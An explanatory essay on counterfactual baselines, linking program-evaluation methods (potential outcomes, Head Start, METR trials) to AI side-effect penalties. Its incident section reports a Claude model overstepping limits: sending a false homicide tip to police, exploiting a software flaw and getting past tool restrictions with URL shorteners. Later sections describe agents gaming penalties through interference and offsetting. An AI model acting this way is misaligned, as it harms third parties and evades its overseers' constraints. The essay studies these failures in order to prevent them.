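# Counterfactual baselines for measuring AI impact: what program evaluation can teach

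## What a baseline is and why impact cannot be measured without one

A baseline is what would have happened without the action or system whose impact someone wants to measure. The impact is the difference between what did happen and the baseline. Suppose a town opens a job-training scheme and its graduates earn more a year later. Some of that rise might have happened without the scheme, so comparing their pay before and after does not show how much of the rise the scheme caused.

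Researchers in two fields have worked on this problem, largely separately. Program evaluation, a branch of economics and statistics, measures what policies and treatments change, and it estimates the baseline from people, firms or regions that did not get the treatment. Research on side effects in AI studies how to build an agent (a program that picks actions in pursuit of a goal) that does its task without changing anything else. It usually takes the baseline from a simulation in which the agent does nothing.

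A small invented example shows the problem both fields face. A maintenance agent works on a server for five days. The server starts with 100 files, and its users add 10 a day. On day 2 the agent needlessly deletes 5 files and schedules a job that will delete 20 more on day 4. On day 3 it can cancel the job.

| Files at the end of | No agent | Agent lets the job run | Agent cancels the job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
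| Day 0 (start) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Day 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| Day 2 | 120 | 115 | 115 |
| Day 3 | 130 | 125 | 125 |
| Day 4 | 140 | 115 | 135 |
| Day 5 | 150 | 125 | 145 |

Suppose the agent lets the job run. The server starts with 100 files and ends with 125, but without the agent it would have grown to 150, so the agent left the server with 25 fewer files. Someone who counts files only at the start and at the end might conclude that the agent added 25, or at least did no harm. More careful counting would not correct this mistake, because the server never held the 150 files needed for the comparison.

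### Two outcomes, one of them never seen

Statisticians describe this situation with potential outcomes. A potential outcome is the outcome a unit (a person, a school, a server) would have under a given treatment, whether or not it received that treatment. Y(1) is the outcome with the treatment, Y(0) is the outcome without it, and the effect on the unit is Y(1) − Y(0). If the treatment is the agent's five days of work, with the job left running, then Y(1) is 125, Y(0) is 150 and the effect is −25 files. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) set out the model in this form and traced its use for causal questions to Rubin's *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies* (1974).

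A unit either gets the treatment or does not, so nobody can observe both outcomes on the same unit. Holland named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. In one of his examples, a fourth-grader takes either a new year-long arithmetic course or the standard one and then sits a test, so only one of the two possible scores can ever be observed. The problem is easier to overlook with a light switch. A person who flicks the switch and sees the room light up feels sure that the light would otherwise have stayed off, but this is an assumption. They would no longer feel sure if the light had been flickering for no apparent reason all evening.

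Holland's emphasis is on the word "observe". We can still learn about the missing outcome, and he distinguished two ways to do so. One, which he called the scientific solution, is to assume that something stays constant. An engineer who has watched the server gain 10 files a day for months can estimate that it would have held 150 files on day 5 without the agent, if these five days are like the earlier ones. The engineer may have excellent grounds for that assumption but cannot test it, because the five days without the agent never happened.

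The statistical solution gives up on the single unit and asks about the average effect over a population:

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

The right-hand side is useful because it contains two separate averages, which different units can supply. If a company runs the agent on half of its servers, those servers provide information about the first average and the other half about the second. How the company picked the servers then matters. If it sent the agent to the busiest ones, the two halves would have differed even without the agent. Rubin set out in his paper to specify what random assignment contributes here. An average can also hide harm to individual servers, since an average effect of zero is compatible with one server losing 25 files and another gaining 25.

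Holland also insisted that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause, so "the agent's effect" is incomplete until someone names the alternative. The server example allows at least three comparisons. Compared with having no agent, an agent that lets the job run has an effect of −25 files, and an agent that cancels it has an effect of −5. Compared with cancelling the job on day 3, leaving it alone has an effect of −20, because by then the first 5 files are gone either way. All three figures are correct answers to different questions, so an evaluator has to state which question is at issue before choosing a method. The exact comparison a study sets out to measure, stated in advance, is called the estimand. It includes the choice of outcome. For example, an agent that deleted 5 documents and created 5 empty ones would have no effect on the number of files but a serious effect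 on their contents.

### Why a list of forbidden actions falls short

Telling an AI agent what it must not do can fail as a substitute for using baselines, as a recent case shows. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by its Claude models: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and using URL shorteners to get past the limits of a tool for fetching pages. US government agencies ran some of the websites involved.

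On 18 July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent an invented tip about an unsolved homicide through a Philadelphia police web form. It had been assigned to make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out, and one of those pages was about the homicide. Anthropic had forbidden the model to buy anything, open or sign in to accounts, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but "the instructions did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic's report as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

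Anthropic judged that the cases it had identified had "minimal real-world impact", which is a claim about a baseline. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam, that nobody forwarded it to the police, and that they did not know of it until Anthropic told them in October. Until then, the investigation presumably went as it would have without the tip, and the difference was one more spam record in a database. The impact was small because the spam filter caught the tip. With a more lenient filter, the same action by the same model might have taken up days of detectives' time.

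A definition built on a baseline covers this action without naming it beforehand. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for pricing the risks of agents' actions, defines an action as having side effects if it changes the probabilities of what happens next to certain external things, compared with a null action, and the agent cannot freely and instantly undo the change by itself. Its examples include form submissions, payments, database writes and emails. Because the comparison is between probabilities, a false tip counts even if a filter happens to catch it. The definition still needs a list, since a contract must designate which external things count. But a list of things worth protecting is probably easier to complete than a list of all the ways to damage them.

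### A penalty for departing from the baseline

Side-effect research studied the same problem in a more abstract setting, reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a numerical reward. At each time step, the agent is in some state (a description of its surroundings) and takes an action. It then receives a reward, and the world moves to a next state with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and training adjusts the policy to increase total reward. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) add a special action, the noop, which stands for doing nothing for one time step. They define it as having the same effect as switching the agent off for that step.

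They wanted an agent that avoids needless damage without a designer having to penalize every possible kind of damage by hand, and they used two examples to show what such an agent must get right. In the first, the agent has to get from A to B quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path. In the second, it has to make an omelette. Left to itself, the agent will irreversibly break the vase in the first example and the eggs in the second. It could spare the vase by taking a little longer, but it can't make an omelette without breaking eggs.

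A general ban cannot tell these cases apart. If the rule is that the agent must never make its starting state unreachable, it saves the vase and also forbids the omelette, however much anyone wants an omelette. Krakovna and colleagues therefore put a price on departures from the baseline and let the agent weigh it against the task. At each step the agent receives

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the task reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ. The resulting state is sₜ₊₁, and s′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline state at the same moment. The deviation measure d expresses the difference between the two states as a number, and β is the weight given to that number.

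Suppose the shortcut through the vase is worth 1 extra unit of reward, the omelette is worth 20, and breaking either the vase or the eggs adds up to a deviation of 1. If β is 5, each breakage carries a penalty of 5. The agent therefore walks around the vase, because the shortcut would gain it only 1, but it breaks the eggs, because the omelette gains it 20. Any β between 1 and 20 gives the same behavior. If β is below 1, the agent also breaks the vase, and if β is above 20, it doesn't make the omelette.

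The formula does not distinguish between breaking the eggs, which is intended, and breaking the vase, which is an accident. It only weighs the reward for an action against the penalty, which can produce the wrong choice. At a β of 5, an agent would smash the vase for a shortcut worth 6 but would not make an omelette worth 4. Much therefore depends on setting β well for tasks nobody has seen yet. A later proposal, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), replaces the fixed weight with one calibrated while the agent runs, which yields formal guarantees on how often violations occur. The server agent is an easier case. Its deletions gained it nothing, so any β above zero would have made deleting the files worse than leaving them alone, provided that the deviation measure registered lost files and the baseline was right.

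According to *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of research on low-impact AI, measuring impact requires three things: a default world to compare with, a measure of the difference, and a model that predicts what an action will do. The default world is the baseline. It can be the starting state, the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing throughout, or the state that would have resulted if it had skipped only its last action.

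The baseline also separates help from harm, which a measure of distance alone does not. If d is the absolute difference in file counts, 25 files too many and 25 too few get the same penalty. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses value instead of distance. Its baseline is the value that people would get, by their own preferences, if nobody deployed the agent, and performance below it is detrimental. The paper adds that a baseline alone cannot show how severe a harm is. A robot that knocks over a vase performs below the baseline but does not cause a catastrophe, so the paper sets the scale with a second, usually much lower, reference value.

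### A simulator on one side, data on the other

The penalty and the unit effect are similar in form because each compares an actual state with the state that would have occurred otherwise. This parallel is an inference from their definitions, and it is limited because the AI designer and the program evaluator work under different conditions.

The designer often has a simulator. In the small grid-like worlds where researchers test these penalties, a program can run the agent, restore the earlier state, and run the same stretch again with noops. If the simulated world involves no chance, this produces both potential outcomes for the same unit, which Holland's fundamental problem rules out in the real world. Whether the results apply to the real world then depends on how closely the simulator resembles it. An engineer could restore a snapshot of the server and let it run for five days without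 the agent, but the 10 new files a day would be missing because the snapshot doesn't include the users who create them.

An exact simulator is rarely available for agents that act through real tools and websites. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes one substitute, ToolEmu, which uses a language model to simulate the tools so that testers can see risky actions without real consequences. The accuracy of the simulated consequences depends on how well the model predicts what the tools would do. The evaluator of a training scheme has no simulator and relies on data about people who did not enrol. Anyone who wanted to know what the false tip changed in Philadelphia would be in much the same position.

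The other difference is that the choice of baseline always affects a penalized agent's incentives. A job-training scheme may run the same way however an economist estimates its effect, though its managers sometimes have reasons to care about the estimate. A penalized agent's deviation from the baseline is part of its reward, so training favors whatever lowers that deviation, including behavior the designer never had in mind. Suppose the designer of the server agent takes the original 100 files as the baseline. On day 5, the agent that lets the destructive job run is 25 files away from the baseline, and the agent that cancels the job is 45 away, so the penalty favors letting the job delete files. Deleting every new file as users save it would lower the penalty further.

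Krakovna and colleagues call it interference when an agent, to avoid a higher penalty, stops events that it did not cause. Economists and statisticians use the same word for an effect of treating one unit on the outcomes of another. For example, if a second server keeps a synchronized copy of the first, the agent's deletions on the first will also appear on the second, and the second will no longer show what a server without an agent looks like. The notation Y(1) and Y(0) assumes that this does not happen, because it lets each unit's outcome depend only on that unit's own treatment. Keeping "interference" for the agent's incentive and calling the effect between units a "spillover", as economists also do, helps avoid confusion.

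## Deciding what "doing nothing" means

Every baseline depends on a choice, called the null, about what happens in place of the agent's action. For the maintenance agent in the server example, "doing nothing" could mean at least four things. In every row of the table below, the agent has let its destructive job run, so the real server holds 125 files at the end of day 5. The baseline figures are hypothetical.

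| Null | What happens over the five days | Files on day 5 | Measured effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A noop at each step | The agent is installed but idle, and users add 10 files a day | 150 | −25 |
| The agent never switched on | Staff notice that nobody is cleaning up and run an old script, which removes 10 files | 140 | −15 |
| A hand-written safe policy | A simple program removes only the 4 files that their owners marked as unwanted | 146 | −21 |
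| The human practice the agent replaced | An administrator clears out 30 files, as in most weeks | 120 | +5 |

The agent behaves identically in all four rows, but a penalty on lost files would count 25, 15, 21 or 0 files against it. The figure of 150 also assumes that nobody else would have done the agent's work.

### An idle agent and an absent one

The noop is the easiest null to compute. Krakovna and colleagues got its outcomes from a perfect model of their small test worlds. In a later paper, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues had the agent learn the outcomes from experience. Where it had not yet tried a noop, they assumed the world would stay as it was. This worked about as well as an exact model in their grid worlds, but the assumption would be poor for anything that keeps moving by itself, such as a car.

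Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that an agent can influence its surroundings just by being present. For example, users who know that a cleaning agent is installed may stop tidying up after themselves, even if the agent never acts. A no-op baseline, in which the agent is present but does nothing, misses this effect because the effect occurs in the baseline too.

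Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, compare the actual world with one in which nobody ever succeeded in turning the AI on. They imagine a start signal that travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. If the signal gets through (event X), the AI runs. If the gas blocks it (¬X), the AI stays off. They then describe the world by a very long list of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. One of the penalties they propose is

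R = max over v of |P(v | X) − P(v | ¬X)|

where v is a possible combination of values for all those variables. R is the largest difference that the AI's being on makes to the probability of any such combination.

The wire is there because probabilities given ¬X make sense only if ¬X can happen. Judging from the set-up, the gas also seems to help keep the worlds with and without the AI comparable. If the AI stayed off because its designers had found a fault or run out of money, the worlds without it would differ in other ways too. A random failure has no such cause, so it works much like random assignment in a trial.

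But people would react to the failure. Armstrong and Levinstein note that the designers would probably try to turn the AI on again. The baseline would then contain the same AI, running a day late, so even a very destructive AI might appear to have changed little. They suggest adapting other methods to keep the AI from taking these attempts into account, which would make the baseline an unrealistic world in which nobody tries again. They also recommend sealing the AI in a box so that people cannot see whether it is active, and any visible impact comes from its decisions rather than its existence.

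### When doing nothing is a crash

If doing nothing would lead to a bad enough outcome, almost any behavior looks harmless by comparison. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent is driving a car on a winding road and would crash if it did nothing at any point. The agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it too.

Suppose an intact car is worth 100 and a clean seat is worth 1. In the baseline, the car crashes and both are lost. An agent that drives well but spills coffee on the seat loses only the clean seat, so a measure that counts only losses relative to the baseline gives it a penalty of 0. A broken mirror or a dented door would also go unpenalized. If the baseline were instead a car that follows the road, the penalty for the spill would be 1. With the crash baseline, a measure that counts differences in both directions would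 be worse, because it would treat the intact car as a deviation of 100, which the agent could remove by crashing.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road as a better default, but add that this kind of inaction is hard to define without reference to the task. Lindner and colleagues make the same point about a car on a highway. Doing nothing is usually safe for a cleaning robot, but it can be disastrous for an agent in charge of something that needs constant control. Starting the baseline earlier does not always help, because an agent may take over from a human driver when the car is already moving. If the default is to take no action, the car crashes soon after the handover. Under Armstrong and Levinstein's default, the handover never takes place, so the human would still be driving.

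### Should the baseline be safe?

Because of these cases, Lindner and colleagues argue that the baseline should represent a safe policy, under which the system harms neither its environment nor itself. An expert could write such a policy by hand, though Lindner and colleagues concede that this can be slow and is not always feasible. They regard safe baselines for continuous control as an open problem that hinders the use of impact penalties there.

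Krakovna and colleagues took a different view in their 2020 paper. Their baseline represents what happens by default, which they accept may be bad. The agent does not cause those bad outcomes, so they are not its side effects, and the baseline is meant to filter them out.

One of their experiments shows why the filter matters. They gave an agent an extra reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable, and put it in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a customer who will eat it. No future task can involve the sushi once it has been eaten, so without a baseline, the agent took the dish off the belt once per episode on average. With a do-nothing baseline, it left the dish alone, because the customer would have eaten the sushi by default.

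Using a safe policy as the baseline can bring the problem back. Suppose the expert who writes the policy includes catching anything that is about to fall. A vase that would have fallen off its shelf on its own is then intact in the baseline, so the agent is penalized for leaving it alone. The penalty gives the agent a reason to prevent accidents, although its designers only wanted it to do no damage.

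But the default view works badly for the car. In the 2020 method, the agent keeps its full extra reward as long as it can do future tasks at least as well as an agent that followed the baseline. If following the baseline crashes the car, tasks that need an intact car no longer count, so the agent can wreck the car without losing extra reward. Only the reward for the driving task would discourage it from crashing.

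The disagreement seems to be mostly about responsibility. If an agent has nothing to do with the vase, it is fair to measure its impact against a world in which the vase falls. But an agent that is driving a car can't claim the car would have crashed anyway, because that would happen only if the agent took the wheel and then let go. One way to reconcile the two positions is to define the default as what would have happened if the agent had never taken on the job, which for the car means that a human would have been driving.

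This null is realistic and usually fairly safe, but measuring against it leaves out any harm that the human would also have done. If the human drivers speed through villages, an agent that speeds just as much has no measured impact. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the measurement is for. An insurer might only want to know whether accidents will become more common, while a designer might want the agent to stop speeding. Krakovna and colleagues left the choice of baseline policy to future work.

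### What the control group did instead

Program evaluators face the same choice, and their rule is that both the treatment and the control condition must be well defined. The notation Y(0) is valid only if each unit has one untreated outcome. If "untreated" covers several conditions with different results, Y(0) has no single value, and the average effect depends on how common each condition is in the control group.

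Head Start, the largest early-childhood education program in the United States, shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. In 2002 the Head Start Impact Study used a lottery to decide which applicants to offer a place. The children offered places made small gains on cognitive tests that faded quickly, and many scholars and policymakers concluded that the program was ineffective.

Kline and Walters (2016), in *Evaluating Public Programs with Close Substitutes*, looked at what children did when they weren't offered a place in Head Start. In the working-paper version (2015), they report that 55% of these children were at home in the first year, 31.5% attended other preschools, and 13.6% got into Head Start anyway. An offer cut the share in other preschools to 8.3%. Of the children who attended Head Start only because of the offer, 34% would otherwise have gone to another preschool.

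Kline and Walters therefore replace Y(0) with two potential outcomes, one for home care and one for other preschools. The effect on first-year test scores, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread), changes with the comparison:

| Comparison | Effect on test scores |
| --- | --- |
| An offer of a place, against no offer | 0.168 |
| Attending Head Start, against whatever the child would otherwise have done | 0.247 |
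| Attending Head Start, against home care | 0.370 |
| Attending Head Start, against other preschools | −0.093 |

The estimates of 0.168 and 0.247 come fairly directly from the lottery. The lottery alone cannot separate Head Start's effect relative to home care from its effect relative to other preschools, because it randomized offers and not what each family would do without one. To separate them, Kline and Walters modeled statistically how families choose among the three options, so those results depend more on assumptions. The estimate against other preschools, −0.093, has a standard error of 0.154, so it is also too imprecise to distinguish statistically from zero. Still, it is fairly clear that Head Start helped children who would have stayed at home, and it probably did about as much for the others as the preschools they would have attended.

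The right figure depends on the decision. A parent choosing between Head Start and home care needs the 0.370. A government considering more places needs the 0.247, because some of the new children will come from other preschools. Kline and Walters write in the working paper that "program substitution is not a design flaw of evaluations", and they show that the 0.247 is the right figure for the government if the other preschools have room for everyone who wants a place.

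The choice of baseline affects costs as well. Many of the other preschools received public money, so the government saves some of it when a child moves to Head Start. In the working paper's calculations, Head Start roughly breaks even without these savings, and its benefits are nearly twice its costs with them. Likewise, an evaluator comparing an AI system with the practice it replaces should include what that practice cost and what harm it did.

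A baseline can also change while the program stays the same. Kline and Walters note that most of the older, more favorable studies compared Head Start with home care, and that other public preschools became much more common over time. A Head Start center whose teaching stayed equally good would have shown a smaller effect in a later lottery.

### Developers who would rather not work without AI

In trials of AI tools, the alternatives can change within months. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial that METR, an organization that tests AI systems, ran in the first half of 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects on which they had worked for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could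 use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

The baseline was an expert working without AI on familiar code, which is a demanding comparison. Tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. They had just worked under both conditions and were still wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down, which is a reason not to rely on people to imagine the baseline.

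In February 2026, METR (2026) reported on a follow-up that started in August 2025, with data from 57 developers, 10 of them from the original trial, on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both estimates point to a speedup, but both intervals include no change.

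METR considers these numbers unreliable, largely because of the control condition. A growing share of developers did not want to do half of their work without AI, even at $50 an hour for tasks of their own choosing. The original trial had paid $150, so the lower rate probably contributed. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. The people and tasks with the most to gain from AI were therefore the most likely to be missing, and METR thinks its estimates probably understate the speedup.

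The trial may also have exaggerated AI's benefit, because someone who relies on AI may work more slowly without it than they would have if AI had never existed. One participant compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Taking a tool away differs from never having introduced it, just as an idle agent differs from an absent one. This comparison is an inference, not a METR finding, and the trial could not show how large such an effect is.

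METR lists several ways to repair the design. Giving developers fixed tasks would stop them from holding some back. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would also reduce the selection of tasks, but more people would refuse to take part, and the trial would be worse at detecting effects. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to accept the no-AI condition. METR also plans to use surveys. *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers*, published by VibecodedThis, reproduces a METR chart in which technical workers estimated in early 2026 that AI made their work 1.6 to 2.1 times more valuable. These estimates measure value rather than time, and given the errors in 2025 estimates, they are weak evidence about the size of the gain. The later results make a speedup more likely than the 2025 trial suggested, but they do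 not establish its size, and they concern tools that are now about a year old.

A company choosing between this year's tools and last year's does not need a no-AI baseline, because its developers would otherwise use last year's tools. Measuring how much AI in general speeds up software development does require one, but recruiting a control group will be increasingly hard.

### Beginners with internet access

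Uplift trials measure how much AI improves people's ability to do something, often something dangerous. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* studied whether large language models (LLMs) help novices with laboratory work in virology. The control group in this 2026 trial could use the internet. The core sequence of tasks was completed by only 4 of 77 participants in the LLM group and 5 of 76 in the internet group. With so few successes, the effect of LLMs on completing the sequence is very uncertain, and the confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the control group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. The LLM group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample.

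*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) also gave its control group standard internet access, but used computer-based tests instead of laboratory work. LLM access raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On one virology test, the average score was 0.277 with LLMs and 0.051 without.

The exception was a long-form virology test, on which the control group scored 0.582 and the LLM group 0.534, a statistically similar result. Participants received the main scientific paper on the subject for this test, and the researchers hypothesize that they therefore only had to interpret the literature, not find it. If they are right, much of the LLMs' advantage on the other tests came from finding information, and one document was enough to remove it. The tests also differ in other ways, so randomizing access to the paper would be a better check.

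Internet access is a reasonable baseline for measuring what LLMs add to the resources people already have, but it changes over time. If a search engine puts AI-written answers above its results, the control group gets part of the treatment, much as the Head Start control group got preschool. A developer about to release another model may also want a narrower comparison with the rival models already available, as some release rules do.

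### Questions to settle before fixing the null

The server agent is a convenient test, since its owner has yet to choose among the four nulls in the table at the start.

1. What decision will the result inform? If the company might rehire the administrator, the baseline should be the administrator's work. If it might switch the agent off tonight, the baseline should be whatever happens to the server tomorrow.
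2. Who would do the work if the agent did not? Records from weeks when the agent was out of service would be better evidence than anyone's guess.
3. What may the comparison group use? The evaluator should write down which scripts and other AI tools are allowed, and then record which ones people really used.
4. Is doing nothing harmful in itself? A designer with a simulator can run the noops and look at the result before using it as a baseline. If the disk fills up and the server fails, an agent that deletes a few needed files will look harmless.
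5. Which harms would the null excuse? If some of the administrator's 30 deletions were mistakes, the company has to decide whether the agent may make as many.
6. How long will the null remain accurate? Once the administrator has left and the old script no longer works, a comparison with either one describes an option that the company no longer has.

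## Choosing when the baseline departs from what the agent did

After deciding what doing nothing means, a designer has to decide when it begins. If an agent has worked for five days, the baseline could be doing nothing on all five, or working for four and doing nothing on the fifth. This choice can change how the agent is judged, and it changes how the agent behaves if it is penalized for departing from the baseline. In the examples below, doing nothing means taking a noop at each step.

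### Three baselines for one agent

Let sₜ be the actual state at time t, and let sₜ⁽ᵏ⁾ be the state at time t if the agent had acted as it really did until time k and then taken only noops. Krakovna and colleagues compare three choices for the baseline state s′ₜ:

- The starting-state baseline is s′ₜ = s₀, the state of the world when the agent began.
- The initial inaction baseline is s′ₜ = sₜ⁽⁰⁾, the state the world would be in now had the agent done nothing from the start.
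- The stepwise inaction baseline is s′ₜ = sₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾, the state the world would be in now had the agent done nothing instead of its last action.

The table applies them to the server agent that deletes 5 files on day 2 and lets its scheduled job delete 20 more on day 4. Each cell gives the number of files in the baseline, with the measured effect in brackets.

| End of | Actual files | Starting state | Initial inaction | Stepwise inaction |
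| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Day 1 | 110 | 100 (+10) | 110 (0) | 110 (0) |
| Day 2 | 115 | 100 (+15) | 120 (−5) | 120 (−5) |
| Day 3 | 125 | 100 (+25) | 130 (−5) | 125 (0) |
| Day 4 | 115 | 100 (+15) | 140 (−25) | 115 (0) |
| Day 5 | 125 | 100 (+25) | 150 (−25) | 125 (0) |

On day 5, the starting-state baseline gives the misleading gain of 25 files, and the initial inaction baseline gives the true loss of 25. The stepwise baseline counts the 5 files deleted on day 2 and nothing afterwards. By day 4 the job is already scheduled, so it deletes 20 files whether or not the agent acts that day, and the loss appears in the baseline too. Designers usually fix this by also comparing inaction rollouts, which are simulated futures where the agent does nothing from a given state onward.

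The initial inaction baseline has its own drawback if the agent receives a penalty every day. It counts the 5 files deleted on day 2 both that day and on each later day, so the daily deviations add up to 60 although only 25 files are missing. The stepwise baseline counts each immediate effect once, on the day of the action.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise baseline and described the assumption behind each baseline. The starting-state baseline assumes that the world was already arranged well when the agent arrived. The initial inaction baseline assumes that processes already under way would have arranged it well. The stepwise baseline assumes that people and other processes keep rearranging things in response to the agent. On the server, these might correspond to a finished archive, a collection that users are still building, and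 a system whose administrators keep adapting to what the agent has done.

### The same comparisons in program evaluation

Program evaluators face a similar choice when a treatment comes in several doses. Let Yₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) be the outcome at time t after doses a₁ to aₜ, where 0 means no dose. Each baseline has a counterpart in this setting, though the pairing is inferred from the definitions.

| Baseline | Counterpart | Effect |
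| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting state | Before-after comparison | Yₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) − Y₀ |
| Initial inaction | Treated versus never treated | Yₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) − Yₜ(0, …, 0) |
| Stepwise inaction | Effect of the last dose, given the earlier ones | Yₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, aₜ) − Yₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, 0) |

Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 150 before treatment and 140 after four weekly doses of a drug. It would have risen to 155 with no doses, and it would have been 142 if the patient had skipped only the fourth. The before-after comparison gives an effect of −10, the comparison with no treatment gives −15, and the comparison with skipping the fourth dose gives −2. A health service deciding whether to pay for the drug needs the −15. A doctor asking whether the fourth dose was worth giving needs the −2, or an estimate that also includes the dose's later effects.

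The −10 is not the answer to either question, because it is based on the assumption that the patient's blood pressure would have stayed at 150 without treatment. A before-after comparison measures the effect of treatment only if Yₜ(0, …, 0) = Y₀, meaning that the outcome would have stayed the same without treatment. The starting-state baseline needs the same condition, sₜ⁽⁰⁾ = s₀. When the condition fails, the estimated effect is wrong, and an agent trained on the difference may also behave badly.

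### Sushi on a belt

Krakovna and colleagues first built their conveyor-belt restaurant to show that behavior. The belt moves the sushi one square closer to the customer after each of the agent's actions. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square. It can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it takes the sushi off the belt, so the task gives it no reason to do so.

A penalty based on the starting state can give the agent a reason to stop a customer from eating sushi. The sushi is uneaten at the start, so the customer's meal counts as a departure from the baseline, which the agent can prevent by removing the dish. The server agent interferes in the same way when it deletes users' new files to get back to 100. Under either inaction baseline, the customer eats the sushi, so the agent gains nothing by stopping them.

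### A vase that the agent rescues and then breaks

The initial inaction baseline can cause a different problem. In another of the small worlds, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. People would want the agent to take the vase off and then leave it alone. But the vase breaks in the world where the agent does nothing, so after the rescue the intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline, and the agent keeps being penalized for it.

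An episode lasts 20 steps. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent loses 2 points for every step the vase spends off the belt. If the vase stays off for 17 steps, the agent keeps 50 − 34 = 16 points. If the agent puts it back after 2 steps, the vase rides to the end and breaks, as in the baseline, and the agent keeps 50 − 4 = 46 points. The agent therefore scores higher by collecting the reward for saving the vase and then putting it back to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

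The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to offset. When the agent lifts the vase off the belt, it receives one penalty for the difference between doing that and leaving the vase there. At the next step the vase is off the belt in the baseline too, so the penalty doesn't continue. But some offsetting is desirable. Cancelling the destructive job would offset the server agent's own earlier action, and a stepwise penalty gives the agent no reason to do that.

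### Baselines and measures tested together

A penalty also needs a deviation measure, and some failures come from the measure rather than the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues tested three measures with each of the three baselines. Two of the measures use reachability, R(x; y), which is how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. It is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never reach y. Discounted reachability shrinks with each step the agent needs to reach y, while undiscounted reachability doesn't depend on the number of steps.

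- Unreachability is 1 − R(sₜ; s′ₜ), the difficulty of getting from the current state to the baseline state.
- Relative reachability is the average, over all states s, of max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0). It measures how much harder states have become to reach than they would be from the baseline.
- Attainable utility is the average, over a set of reward functions, of the absolute difference between the most reward the agent could collect from the baseline state and from the current state.

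A weakness of unreachability is that it can be equally high for a minor effect and a serious one. In one example, the agent has to push a box out of its way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently. A slightly longer route pushes it to the side, where the agent can still move it. The agent ends up on the other side of the box either way and can't restore the exact starting state. Unreachability is therefore at its maximum of 1 for both routes, and the agent takes the shorter one. Relative reachability is higher for the corner because a stuck box puts many more states out of reach.

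The agents learned by trial and error over 10,000 episodes, exploring at random less as training went on. Krakovna and colleagues averaged results over 20 runs and scaled them so that 1 meant the desired behavior and 0 the undesired one. For each penalty, they tried eight values of the weight β, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the best. The stepwise penalties included inaction rollouts.

| World and bad behavior | Starting state | Initial inaction | Stepwise inaction |
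| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sushi: taking the dish | Relative reachability and attainable utility fail | All pass | All pass |
| Vase: putting it back on the belt | All pass | Mixed | All pass |
| Box: pushing it into the corner | Unreachability fails | Unreachability fails | Unreachability fails |

Unreachability passed the sushi test with the starting-state baseline, but for a poor reason. The starting state becomes unreachable whatever the agent does, so the penalty is always 1 and doesn't affect the agent's choices. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 on the same test.

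The mixed result for the vase depends on whether the measure penalizes the rescue. The agent put the vase back under discounted unreachability, discounted relative reachability, and every measure that counted gains as well as losses. It did not do so under undiscounted unreachability, or under undiscounted relative reachability that counted only losses. Those two measures don't penalize reversible actions such as lifting the vase, so the agent has nothing to offset. Attainable utility limited to losses gave an uncertain result, which Krakovna and colleagues attributed to incomplete learning.

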